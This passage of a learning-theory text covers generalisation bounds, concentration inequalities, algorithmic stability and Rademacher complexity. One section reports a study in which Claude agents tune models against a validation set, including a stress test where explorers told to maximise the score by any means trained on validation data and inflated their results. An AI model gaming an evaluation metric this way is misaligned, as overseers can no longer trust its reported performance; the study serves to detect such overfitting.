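- If they disagree on only 1% of examples, and the worse one is always wrong there, it can tie with the better one only if no such example appears in the sample. The probability of that is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

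The relevant quantity is the variance of the excess loss D = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z), whose mean is the excess risk of h. The Bernstein condition requires a constant C such that, for every h in H,

E[D²] ≤ C · E[D].

The variance of D is at most E[D²], so it is also at most C times the mean of D. For the zero-one loss, E[D²] is the probability that exactly one of the two predictors errs. The condition then means that a predictor nearly as good as h* must make nearly the same mistakes. C is 100 in the first case above and 1 in the second. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) credits the condition to Bartlett and Mendelson (2006).

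To derive the faster rate, let d be the excess risk of some h. The algorithm can return h only if the average of D on the sample is zero or less, which is at least d below its mean. The proof of Bernstein's inequality also works for variables whose mean is not zero, with E[D²] in place of the variance. Since −D is at most 1, it gives

P(average of D ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−nd²/(2(E[D²] + d/3))) ≤ exp(−nd/(2C + 2/3)).

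The second step uses the Bernstein condition, which cancels one factor of d. A union bound over the class then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ (2C + 2/3) ln(|H|/δ)/n.

*Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (Mehta, 2016) gives this result with the same constants. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) explains it with a rough calculation. The comparison of h with h* has a random error of order √(Cd/n). The algorithm is likely to return h only if d is no larger than this error, and d ≤ √(Cd/n) implies d ≤ C/n.

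The condition holds with C = 1 if h* has zero risk, because D is then the loss of h, and the square of a number between 0 and 1 is at most the number itself. According to *Deep learning* (2021), researchers have used this case to prove fast rates since Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work in the early 1970s.

The condition also holds under bounded label noise, a case that *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes to Mammen and Tsybakov. Suppose that H contains the best possible classifier and that, for every input, the label differs from that classifier's answer with probability at most s < 1/2. Wherever h disagrees with the best classifier, D² is 1 and the expected value of D is at least 1 − 2s, so the condition holds with C = 1/(1 − 2s). The table gives the resulting bound on the excess risk for a million predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

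| Largest noise rate, s | C | Bound on the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.45 points |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.53 points |
| 45% | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 49% | 50 | 16.9 points |

With 10% noise, even the best classifier may misclassify a tenth of all examples, but the excess risk is still at most about half a percentage point. With 49% noise, the bound is worse than the 4.3-point bound that holds without any condition on the noise.

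A weaker condition, E[D²] ≤ C · E[D]^q with q between 0 and 1, gives an excess risk of order (ln(|H|/δ)/n)^(1/(2 − q)). Setting q = 0 gives the slow rate, q = 1 gives the fast rate, and q = 1/2 gives a rate of n^(−2/3).

For regression, van der Laan derives the condition from the curvature of the risk if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. A finite class with more than one member is never convex, so this derivation does not cover it. Mehta cites a lower bound of order √(ln|H|/n) on the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser over finite classes, even for losses with suitable curvature. For the squared loss, Audibert's empirical star algorithm (2008) improves on this rate, with excess risk of order ln(|H|/δ)/n. It finds ĥ, then minimises the empirical risk again over all mixtures of ĥ with one other member of H.

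The Bernstein condition explains why learning can be fast, but we can rarely use it to certify a particular predictor. Bousquet and colleagues note that the constants in the noise conditions generally cannot be estimated from data.

### Unequal weights and code length

The union bound does not require every predictor to have the same failure probability. Before seeing the sample, give each predictor h a weight π(h) ≥ 0 such that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of π(h)δ. The total is still at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

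L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is the Occam's razor bound. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the earlier bound, but unequal weights allow H to be countably infinite. For example, if the predictors are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can give the i-th a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), since these weights add up to 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for the first predictor and 3.9 for the millionth.

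Seldin describes δ as a confidence budget that the weights divide among the predictors. The weights are often called a prior, although van Erven (2014) notes in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that they need not reflect belief. The bound holds for any weights fixed before seeing the sample, though poorly chosen ones make it loose. It no longer holds if the weights are chosen after seeing the sample, since one could then give all the weight to ĥ and avoid any penalty for having searched. Van Erven also shows that each predictor can have its own λ in the Cramér-Chernoff bound without further penalty, because the best λ for h depends on π(h) and not on the sample.

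One way to choose the weights is to encode each predictor as a string of bits, using a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If the codeword of h has k bits, its weight is π(h) = 2^(−k). These weights add up to at most 1, because a sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as bits, begins with a given k-bit codeword with probability 2^(−k) and cannot begin with two different codewords.

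The term ln(1/π(h)) is now k ln 2, so the margin depends on the length of the predictor's description. The table gives the bounds for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Description length | Margin | Bound on the risk if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.9 points | 0.17% |
| 100 bits | 6.0 points | 0.72% |
| 1,000 bits | 18.7 points | 7.0% |
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 points | 69% |

Twenty bits are enough to number a million predictors. The choice of code matters because a predictor with a short description in one code may have a long one in another.

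Seldin applies the bound to decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the questions are fixed, a tree of depth d is determined by the labels of its 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) such trees. Seldin gives depth d a total weight of 2^(−(d+1)) and divides it equally among these trees, which gives each tree a description of 2^d + d + 1 bits. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 3.8 points at depth 5 and 19.0 at depth 10. The deeper tree therefore has the better bound only if its training error is at least 15 points lower.

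### Research agents with a token limit

A description can also be a message in ordinary language, if something can turn it into a predictor. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, published in June 2026, uses this idea to study why machine-learning researchers overfit so little when they reuse the same benchmarks for years.

In the main experiment, an "explorer" agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, repeatedly changed a training script, trained a model and saw its score on a validation set. A second agent read the record of the search and summarised the best strategy in a message of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh "reproducer" agent received only this message and the training data, so information from the validation set could reach the reproducer's model only through the message.

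If the vocabulary V has |V| tokens, there are at most |V|^(B+1) messages of up to B tokens. Each message leads to one model once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed. The finite-class bound, in its two-sided form, limits the difference between the validation error and the true error of the reproducer's model to

√(((B + 1) ln|V| + ln(2/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the size of the validation set. This is a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32-token messages and δ = 0.05, it is 19.6 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6.2 points for 50,000. Most strings of 32 tokens are nonsense, and the bound gives them the same weight as sensible advice. The researchers suggest using a language model's probabilities as weights instead, but how to construct such a prior for these messages is still an open question.

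The measured results were much better than the bound. The researchers tested eight datasets, covering tables, text, images and other tasks, and compared the agents at 41 points where the explorer had reached a new best score. In 38 of the 41 cases, the reproducer with a 32-token message beat the explorer's validation score or came within a relative 5% of it. Reproducers with an empty message only matched the explorer's first attempts, so the messages carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, performance held up with 16 tokens and fell sharply with 8.

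In another experiment, the explorer learned after each submission only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. It still did as well as an explorer that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

The limit on feedback also gives a bound for the explorer's own models, even though each submission depends on earlier replies. If we fix a sequence of replies in advance and feed it to the explorer, the resulting model does not depend on the validation set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The replies in the real run must match one of these sequences, so a union bound over all possible sequences extends the result to the real run.

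With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can arise in about 14 million ways, since the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other six improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. For 5,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 4.7 points. The kl inequality reduced the margins on the five classification datasets to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stage. Validation accuracy differed from accuracy on held-out data by 0 to 1.9 points, and all the differences were within the bounds.

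To try to make the method fail, the researchers also gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token messages fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 of these cases, and in 6 of the other 64. But these explorers trained directly on the validation data, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the method would detect subtler overfitting.

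Both bounds assume that the agents have no other information about the validation set. A language model that saw the validation data during its own training would violate this assumption. The explorers' gradual improvement and the poor results with very short messages are evidence that this did not happen, but the researchers say only new datasets would settle the question more directly.

### Near-identical predictors and uncountable classes

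The union bound adds up failure probabilities as if the predictors failed on different samples. Similar predictors fail on mostly the same samples, so the sum can be far too large. Suppose each predictor compares a number between 0 and 1 with a threshold, and a million thresholds are evenly spaced over this interval. If the inputs are spread evenly too, neighbouring predictors disagree on about one input in a million. On a sample of 10,000 inputs, the million predictors produce at most 10,001 different patterns of answers. Yet the union bound gives the same margin as it would for a million unrelated predictors, and using a trillion thresholds would raise that margin from 2.9 percentage points to 3.9.

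This helps explain why the union bound can be pessimistic about benchmarks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cites Mania and colleagues (2019), who argue that the models people submit often make very similar predictions, and who prove tighter bounds for such models.

If every real number between 0 and 1 is a possible threshold, the class is uncountable, and even unequal weights cannot give every predictor a useful bound. Fewer than k predictors can have a weight above 1/k, because the weights add up to at most 1. Taking k = 2, 3, 4 and so on shows that only countably many predictors can have a positive weight. For the others, ln(1/π(h)) is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Later sections deal with such classes by counting the patterns of answers on a sample, or by replacing the sum over predictors with an average.

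## Functions of the whole sample and algorithmic stability

Nearly all the tail bounds so far are for sums of independent terms, but two quantities that matter for generalisation are not such sums. One is the largest gap in a class, the maximum of L(h) − L̂(h) over all h in H. The other is the gap of the predictor ĥ that an algorithm returns, where each of the n training losses depends on the whole sample through ĥ. Both are still functions of n independent examples, and the Cramér-Chernoff method extends to such functions as long as no single example can change the value much.

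### Martingale differences and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality

Let f be any function of the independent examples z₁, …, zₙ. Suppose we look at the examples one at a time and update the expected value of f after each. The i-th update changes it by

Dᵢ = E[f | z₁, …, zᵢ] − E[f | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁].

The expected value is E[f] before the first example and f itself after the last, so the changes D₁, …, Dₙ sum to f − E[f]. The changes generally depend on one another, but each has mean zero given the earlier examples, because the current expected value is the average of the possible next ones. Terms with this property are called martingale differences.

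Suppose that, given the earlier examples, Dᵢ always lies in some interval of length cᵢ. The interval may move with the earlier examples, but its length is fixed. Hoeffding's lemma then gives

E[e^(λDᵢ) | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁] ≤ e^(λ²cᵢ²/8).

For a sum of independent terms, the moment generating function splits into factors all at once. Here we have to remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last. The terms D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁ do not depend on zₙ, so

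E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ))] = E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)) E[e^(λDₙ) | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁]] ≤ e^(λ²cₙ²/8) E[e^(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁))].

Repeating this for Dₙ₋₁, Dₙ₋₂ and so on gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²V/8, where V = c₁² + … + cₙ². This is the same bound on ψ as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, so the same choice, λ = 4t/V, gives

P(D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2t²/V).

This is the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, Hajek and Raginsky (2019) state it for martingales in general, not only those that come from a function of independent examples.

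### McDiarmid's inequality

To apply the inequality to f, we need the lengths cᵢ. The function f has bounded differences if replacing zᵢ, with all other examples fixed, never changes f by more than cᵢ. In that case Dᵢ lies in an interval of length cᵢ, and this is where the proof uses independence. Once we fix the earlier examples, Dᵢ depends only on zᵢ. It is the average of f over the later examples, minus a constant. The later examples have the same distribution whatever zᵢ is, so changing zᵢ from x to x′ changes Dᵢ by an average of differences in f, none of which exceeds cᵢ. Hence

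P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)),

and the same bound holds for P(f − E[f] ≤ −t). This is McDiarmid's inequality, published in 1989. If f is a sum of bounded terms, it is Hoeffding's inequality.

McDiarmid's inequality also covers functions whose mean is hard to compute. Lugosi gives the example of two random sequences of coin tosses and the longest subsequence that appears in both. If the two sequences are long and have the same length, the mean length of this subsequence is somewhere between 76% and 84% of that length. Changing one toss alters the length of the subsequence by at most 1. For two sequences of 1,000 tosses, the inequality with 2,000 variables shows that the subsequence's length is within 61 of its mean with probability at least 95%, even though we don't know the mean that precisely.

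In learning, the main application is bounding the largest gap in a class. Replacing one example changes every L̂(h) by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap therefore exceeds its expected value by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single fixed predictor. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.2 percentage points for any class, finite or infinite. The richness of the class affects only the expected value, which is the subject of the next section.

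### The Efron-Stein inequality

McDiarmid's inequality has the same weakness as Hoeffding's, which is that the bound does not depend on the variance. For this reason Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method*, call it too rigid for many situations, though they praise its simplicity.

The variance of f can be much smaller than the constants cᵢ suggest. Let f⁽ⁱ⁾ be the value of f after we replace zᵢ with a fresh example. The Efron-Stein inequality is

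Var(f) ≤ ½ (E[(f − f⁽¹⁾)²] + … + E[(f − f⁽ⁿ⁾)²]).

The Efron–Stein inequality is an equality for sums, which are in this sense the least concentrated functions of independent variables. Lugosi applies it to the lowest training error in a finite class, attained by the classifier ĥ, with the zero-one loss. Replacing an example can raise the lowest number of errors only if ĥ was right on the old example and is wrong on the new one, and then by at most 1. The variance of the lowest training error is therefore at most E[L(ĥ)]/n. If the expected risk E[L(ĥ)] is 2% and n is 1,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.45 percentage points. Knowing only that each example changes the training error by at most 1/n would give a bound of 1.6 percentage points.

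### The entropy method

The entropy method, which Michel Ledoux developed in the 1990s, turns variance bounds of this kind into exponential tail bounds. The entropy of a positive random variable Y is

Ent(Y) = E[Y ln Y] − E[Y] ln E[Y],

which is zero if Y is constant and positive otherwise. Take Y = e^(λf), and let ψ be the cumulant generating function of f − E[f]. Differentiating ψ shows that

Ent(e^(λf))/E[e^(λf)] = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

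The left side is also the KL divergence between the exponentially tilted distribution of the sample and the original one. An upper bound on the entropy therefore gives an inequality relating ψ to its derivative.

To find such a bound, we first split the entropy by coordinates. Let Entᵢ(Y) be the entropy of Y when only zᵢ is random and the other examples are fixed. For independent examples,

Ent(Y) ≤ E[Ent₁(Y) + … + Entₙ(Y)].

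Lugosi derives this from Han's inequality in information theory, which holds because conditioning on more variables never increases the average uncertainty about another variable.

Next we bound each term. With the other examples fixed, f varies over an interval of length at most cᵢ. Let ψᵢ be its cumulant generating function in this situation. Relative to the mean of e^(λf) over zᵢ, the entropy is λψᵢ′(λ) − ψᵢ(λ). This is zero at λ = 0 and has derivative λψᵢ″(λ). As in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, ψᵢ″ is at most cᵢ²/4, so integrating gives at most λ²cᵢ²/8. Adding up the n terms, we get

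λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) ≤ λ²V/8.

The last step is Herbst's argument. Divide both sides by λ². The left side becomes the derivative of ψ(λ)/λ, so this ratio has slope at most V/8. As λ approaches zero, the ratio approaches ψ′(0), the mean of f − E[f], which is zero. Integrating from zero gives ψ(λ)/λ ≤ λV/8, or

ψ(λ) ≤ λ²V/8.

The Cramér-Chernoff bound then gives e^(−2t²/V), which is McDiarmid's inequality again.

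This longer route helps because the coordinate bounds can use how much f actually changes. Lugosi proves that if the squared changes (f − f⁽ⁱ⁾)² add up to at most C for every sample and every set of replacements, then f deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−t²/(4C)). This exponent is an eighth of McDiarmid's when C = V. But C can be much smaller than V, because V adds up the largest influence of each example even if no single sample gives every example its largest influence.

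Boucheron and colleagues allow the sum of squared changes to be random. For a given sample, let V₊ be the expected sum of (f − f⁽ⁱ⁾)² over the replacements that lower f. Its mean E[V₊] is the Efron-Stein bound on the variance of f. If the moment generating function of V₊ satisfies a suitable bound, so that V₊ is rarely far above its mean, then f has a sub-gamma upper tail with variance factor 2E[V₊].

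The same argument gives a Poisson-type bound for self-bounding functions. A non-negative function is self-bounding if removing any one example lowers it by between 0 and 1, and the n possible reductions add up to at most the function itself. An example is the number of species among 10,000 trapped insects, since removing an insect lowers the count only if it is the sole member of its species. For such functions, Lugosi shows that

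ψ(λ) ≤ E[f](e^λ − λ − 1),

so f concentrates at least as well as this bound gives for a Poisson variable with the same mean. If the expected number of species is 100, the count exceeds it by more than 25.5 with probability at most 5%. McDiarmid's inequality gives 122.4.

### Talagrand's inequality with Bousquet's constants

The most important result of this kind for learning theory concerns the largest gap in a class. Michel Talagrand proved it first. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, recount how Ledoux found a much simpler proof with the entropy method, Massart refined that proof to obtain explicit constants, and Bousquet found the sharp ones. Let U be the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over the class, and let σ² be the largest variance of the loss of any predictor in it. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 −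 δ,

U ≤ E[U] + √(2(σ² + 2E[U]) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

If the class has only one predictor, E[U] is zero and the bound is exactly Bernstein's inequality. For a larger class, taking a maximum adds two terms to the bound, E[U] itself and the 2E[U] beside the variance. Klein and Rio proved a similar bound for the lower tail, with ln(1/δ)/n as the last term.

Suppose every predictor in a class has a risk of at most 2%, E[U] is half a percentage point, and there are 10,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the inequality bounds the amount by which U exceeds its expected value by 0.43 points, compared with 1.22 under McDiarmid's inequality. But σ² is the largest variance in the class, so adding a single predictor with a risk of 50% raises this bound to 1.26 points and removes the benefit. To keep the benefit, one has to apply the inequality only to the part of the class that contains the good predictors.

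Wu and Yang also treat the opposite problem of showing that a class contains no good predictor, which is easier. Let h* be the predictor with the lowest risk. The lowest training error in the class is at most L̂(h*), and h* does not depend on the sample, so an inequality for a single predictor is enough. For example, if the lowest training error on 1,000 examples is 10%, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that every predictor in the class has a risk of at least 6.1%. This holds however many parameters the predictors have.

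### Uniformly stable algorithms

A bound on the largest gap covers every predictor in the class, including those the algorithm would never return. The alternative is to study the algorithm itself. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing any one training example changes the loss of the returned predictor by at most γ at every possible point z. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave this definition in 2002.

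For example, suppose the answers are numbers between 0 and 1, the loss is the absolute error, and the algorithm predicts the average answer of the k training examples closest to the input. Replacing one training example changes at most one of these k neighbours, so the prediction moves by at most 1/k, and γ = 1/k. The one-nearest-neighbour rule always has zero training error, but its γ is 1, so stability gives no guarantee for it.

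Stability bounds the expected gap almost immediately. Let zᵢ′ be a fresh example, and let ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the predictor that the algorithm returns when zᵢ′ replaces zᵢ. The two examples have the same distribution, so the expected loss of ĥ on zᵢ equals the expected loss of ĥ⁽ⁱ⁾ on zᵢ′. By stability, this is within γ of the expected loss of ĥ on zᵢ′. And that is the expected risk of ĥ, because zᵢ′ played no part in choosing ĥ. Averaging over i gives

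|E[L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)]| ≤ γ.

A small expected gap does not rule out a large gap on the sample in hand. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore applied McDiarmid's inequality to the gap. Replacing one example changes L(ĥ) by at most γ. It changes n − 1 of the training losses by at most γ each and the remaining one by at most 1, so L̂(ĥ) changes by at most γ + 1/n. The gap thus has bounded differences with cᵢ = 2γ + 1/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ

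L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + γ + (2γ + 1/n) √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

The part with 1/n is Hoeffding's margin, the sampling error that even a fixed predictor has. The rest comes from letting the predictor depend on the sample, and it is of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)). If γ is about 1/n, the two parts are of the same order and the bound is good. The bound is poor for less stable algorithms. For example, if the nearest-neighbour rule uses k = √n neighbours, then γ = 1/√n. The expected gap is then at most 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples, but the high-probability margin is about √(2 ln(1/δ)). At δ = 0.05 this margin is 2.45, or 245 percentage points, for every sample size.

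Values of γ well above 1/n are a practical concern beyond nearest neighbours, because the stability of iterative training methods can get worse as the number of steps increases (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026, *Algorithmic Stability I*).

### Removing the extra factors

The gap between γ in expectation and γ√n with high probability took more than twenty years to close. In 2018, Feldman and Vondrák reduced the stability term to order √(γ ln(1/δ)). They also bounded the mean squared gap by a constant times γ² + 1/n, which suggested that the √n was an artefact of the proof. In 2019 they reached γ ln n ln(n/δ), and in 2020 Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved this to γ ln n ln(1/δ) and asked whether the ln n could go too. In 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that it can. For a uniformly γ-stable algorithm with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most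 a constant times

γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The table gives the stability term alone for γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Result | Stability term | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ ln(1/δ)) | 0.17 | 0.055 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.12 | 0.23 |
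| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.28 | 0.041 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.030 | 0.0030 |

The sampling term √(ln(1/δ)/n) is 0.017 for 10,000 examples and 0.0017 for a million. For an algorithm with γ = 1/√n, the stability term in the 2020 bound is 16 times the sampling term for 10,000 examples and 24 times for a million. In the new bound it is 1.7 times the sampling term for every n, so the algorithm now has a guarantee of the same order as a predictor fixed in advance.

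The constants are large, however. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the p-th moment of the gap by

(E|L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 31pγ + 4√(p/n) for every p ≥ 2.

Markov's inequality for the p-th power, with p = ln(1/δ), shows that the gap exceeds e times this quantity with probability at most δ. With γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the margin for a million examples is 27 percentage points. The explicit constants of the 2020 result give 555 points by the same argument, and McDiarmid's inequality gives 245. For a hundred million examples, the three margins are 2.7, 75 and 245 points. For 10,000 examples, all three exceed 100 points and are therefore vacuous. The first falls below 100 points only at about 74,000 examples.

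### Why the influences cancel

McDiarmid's inequality is loose here because it allows for the largest influence each example could have on the gap, whereas in a typical sample these influences mostly cancel. To show this, the proof first approximates the gap using predictors trained without the example they are tested on. For each i, train on the sample with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, and let gᵢ be the resulting predictor's risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. By stability, g₁ + … + gₙ is within 2nγ of n times the gap. Each gᵢ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed, because the predictor is trained without zᵢ. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

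We split gᵢ into its average given zᵢ alone and a remainder rᵢ. The averages are independent, so Bernstein's inequality bounds their sum and gives the sampling term. The remainder rᵢ has mean zero given zᵢ alone, and also given all the other examples.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use a small example to show how large a sum of such remainders can be. Let s₁, …, sₙ be independent fair signs, each −1 or 1, and let rᵢ be γsᵢ/2 times the sum of the other signs. Flipping another sign changes rᵢ by exactly γ, and the remainders add up to

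(γ/2)((s₁ + … + sₙ)² − n).

The sum of the signs is usually of order √n, so this total is usually of order γn. McDiarmid's inequality gives only a bound of order γn√n, because flipping one sign when all of them agree changes the total by about 2γn. The example also explains why the factor is ln(1/δ) rather than its square root. The squared sum of the signs exceeds 2n ln(1/δ) with probability roughly δ, so the total can reach about γn ln(1/δ), and dividing by n gives γ ln(1/δ).

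The hard part is proving the same bound for all remainders of this kind. The earlier proofs grouped the examples into blocks of doubling size and bounded one level of blocks at a time. Adding up the contributions of the about log₂ n levels produced the ln n. The new proof handles all pairs of examples together.

Let R = r₁ + … + rₙ. The p-th moment norm of R, (E|R|^p)^(1/p), is the largest value of E[Ru] over functions u of the sample whose q-th moment norm is at most 1, where q = p/(p − 1). Because each rᵢ has mean zero in both senses, we can write E[Ru] as a sum over pairs (i, j). Each term multiplies the change in rᵢ when we replace zⱼ by a mixed difference of a smoothed version of u. Stability bounds the change in rᵢ. The mixed difference compares the smoothed function's values at four samples: the original, one with zᵢ replaced, one with zⱼ replaced, and one with both replaced.

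It remains to bound the mixed differences over all pairs at once. The authors treat the pair itself as random and study the operator that maps u to its mixed difference at a random pair. This operator never increases the mean square, whatever n is. That settles p = 2, but for large p the exponent q is close to 1, and the proof needs a bound in terms of E|u|. To get one, they split u into a bounded part and a part that comes from a function equal to zero outside a rare set of samples. A mixed difference of that function can be non-zero only if at least one of its four samples is in the rare set. The probability of this is at most four times that of the set, no matter how many pairs there are, so no factor of ln n appears. Interpolating between the two estimates costs a factor proportional to p. If replacing another example changes each rᵢ by at most γ, the result is

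(E|R|^p)^(1/p) ≤ 15pnγ.

The corresponding bound from 2020, which covers the whole sum of the gᵢ, has a coefficient of about 17⌈log₂ n⌉ instead of 15. For a million examples, this coefficient is 339.

### Optimality and faster rates

Only the constants can still improve. For every n and γ, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct a learning problem and a uniformly γ-stable algorithm whose gap is at least

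(1/256) × the smaller of 1 and γp + √(p/n)

with probability at least e^(−p), for every p ≥ 1. In the main case, each example has a huge number of yes-or-no features, and each feature is "yes" half the time. In most samples no feature is "yes" for more than three quarters of the examples, but occasionally one is, by luck. The algorithm then lowers the loss at every point with that feature, by γ/2 for each example above the three-quarters threshold, up to a cap. This helps at least three quarters of the training examples but only half of fresh ones, so the training error understates the risk. Each further example above the threshold makes the event less likely by at most a constant factor. With probability δ the excess can therefore be proportional to ln(1/δ), which gives a gap of order γ ln(1/δ).

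In a sharper version of the theorem, the sampling term depends on the variance of the loss of ĥ on fresh data, as in Bernstein's inequality, so it can shrink faster than 1/√n when this variance is small. If γ and the risk of ĥ are both of order 1/n, so is the whole bound.

The same technique settles a question about excess risk that dates from 2009. Suppose the loss has bounded slope and is strongly convex in the predictor's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is then of order 1/n. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of order 1/(nδ), which is poor for small δ. In 2021, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved the order to ln n ln(1/δ)/n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain a bound of order ln(1/δ)/n that does not depend on the number of parameters.

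## Infinite classes, Rademacher complexity and VC dimension

Let U again be the largest value of L(h) − L̂(h) over all h in H. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far U can exceed its mean, but we still need to bound E[U]. A union bound over patterns of answers on the sample is not enough, because U also depends on the true risks, which can differ between predictors that agree on the whole sample.

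### Symmetrisation

The remedy is to replace the true risk with an average over a second sample z₁′, …, zₙ′, independent of the first and from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect this "ghost sample", which exists only in the proof. If L̂′(h) is the average loss on it, then L(h) = E[L̂′(h)]. The largest of several expectations is never more than the expectation of the largest, so

E[U] ≤ E[max over h of (L̂′(h) − L̂(h))].

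The difference on the right is the average of the n terms ℓ(h, zᵢ′) − ℓ(h, zᵢ). Swapping zᵢ and zᵢ′ flips the sign of the i-th term for every h at once, but the two examples are interchangeable, so the expectation stays the same. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each i and multiply the i-th term by the resulting sign sᵢ, which is −1 or 1:

E[U] ≤ E[max over h of (1/n) Σ sᵢ(ℓ(h, zᵢ′) − ℓ(h, zᵢ))].

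Finally, let the two halves of the sum choose their own h, which can only increase the result. Since −sᵢ has the same distribution as sᵢ, both halves have the same expectation, and

E[U] ≤ 2R, where R = E[max over h of (1/n)(s₁ℓ(h, z₁) + … + sₙℓ(h, zₙ))].

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, named after the random signs, which are called Rademacher variables. Together with McDiarmid's inequality, this shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

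L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

### Fitting random labels

For a class with one predictor, R is zero because each sign has mean zero. R is large if, for most draws of the signs, some predictor has high losses where the sign is 1 and low losses where it is −1.

For the zero-one loss with two possible answers, this has a simple meaning. Let R̂ be the average over the signs alone, with the sample fixed, so that R = E[R̂]. Write the answers as −1 and 1, so that the loss of h on (x, y) is (1 − yh(x))/2. The constant 1/2 contributes the same amount for every h, and this amount averages to zero. What remains is −sᵢyᵢh(xᵢ)/2, and −sᵢyᵢ is again a fair random sign. It follows that

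R̂ = 1/2 − (the average of the lowest training error in H on coin-flip labels).

One can therefore estimate R̂ by replacing the labels with coin flips and training again, which, as Bousquet and colleagues point out, is no harder than minimising the training error on the real labels. If the best predictor in the class still gets 48% of the random labels wrong on average, R̂ is 0.02 and adds four percentage points to the bound. If the class can fit any labels perfectly, 2R̂ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. This is a problem for large neural networks, which a later section covers. The minimisation has to be exact, because a training algorithm that misses the best fit to the random labels underestimates R̂.

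To use R̂ in a bound, apply McDiarmid's inequality to U − 2R̂, whose mean is at most zero. Replacing one example changes U and R̂ by at most 1/n each, and U − 2R̂ by at most 3/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R̂ + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is three times as large as before, but everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the sample. Bousquet and colleagues state a smaller last term, √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), but their proof uses McDiarmid's inequality twice and gives 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

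### Massart's lemma

To bound R̂ without retraining anything, we need to know how large the maximum of many random sums can be. Let Y₁, …, Y_N have mean zero, and let each be sub-Gaussian with variance proxy v. They may depend on one another in any way. Massart's lemma is

E[max of Y₁, …, Y_N] ≤ √(2v ln N).

For any λ > 0,

e^(λE[max Yⱼ]) ≤ E[e^(λ max Yⱼ)] ≤ E[e^(λY₁)] + … + E[e^(λY_N)] ≤ Ne^(λ²v/2).

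The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of a mean is at most the mean of the exponential. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max Yⱼ] ≤ (λ²v/2 + ln N)/λ,

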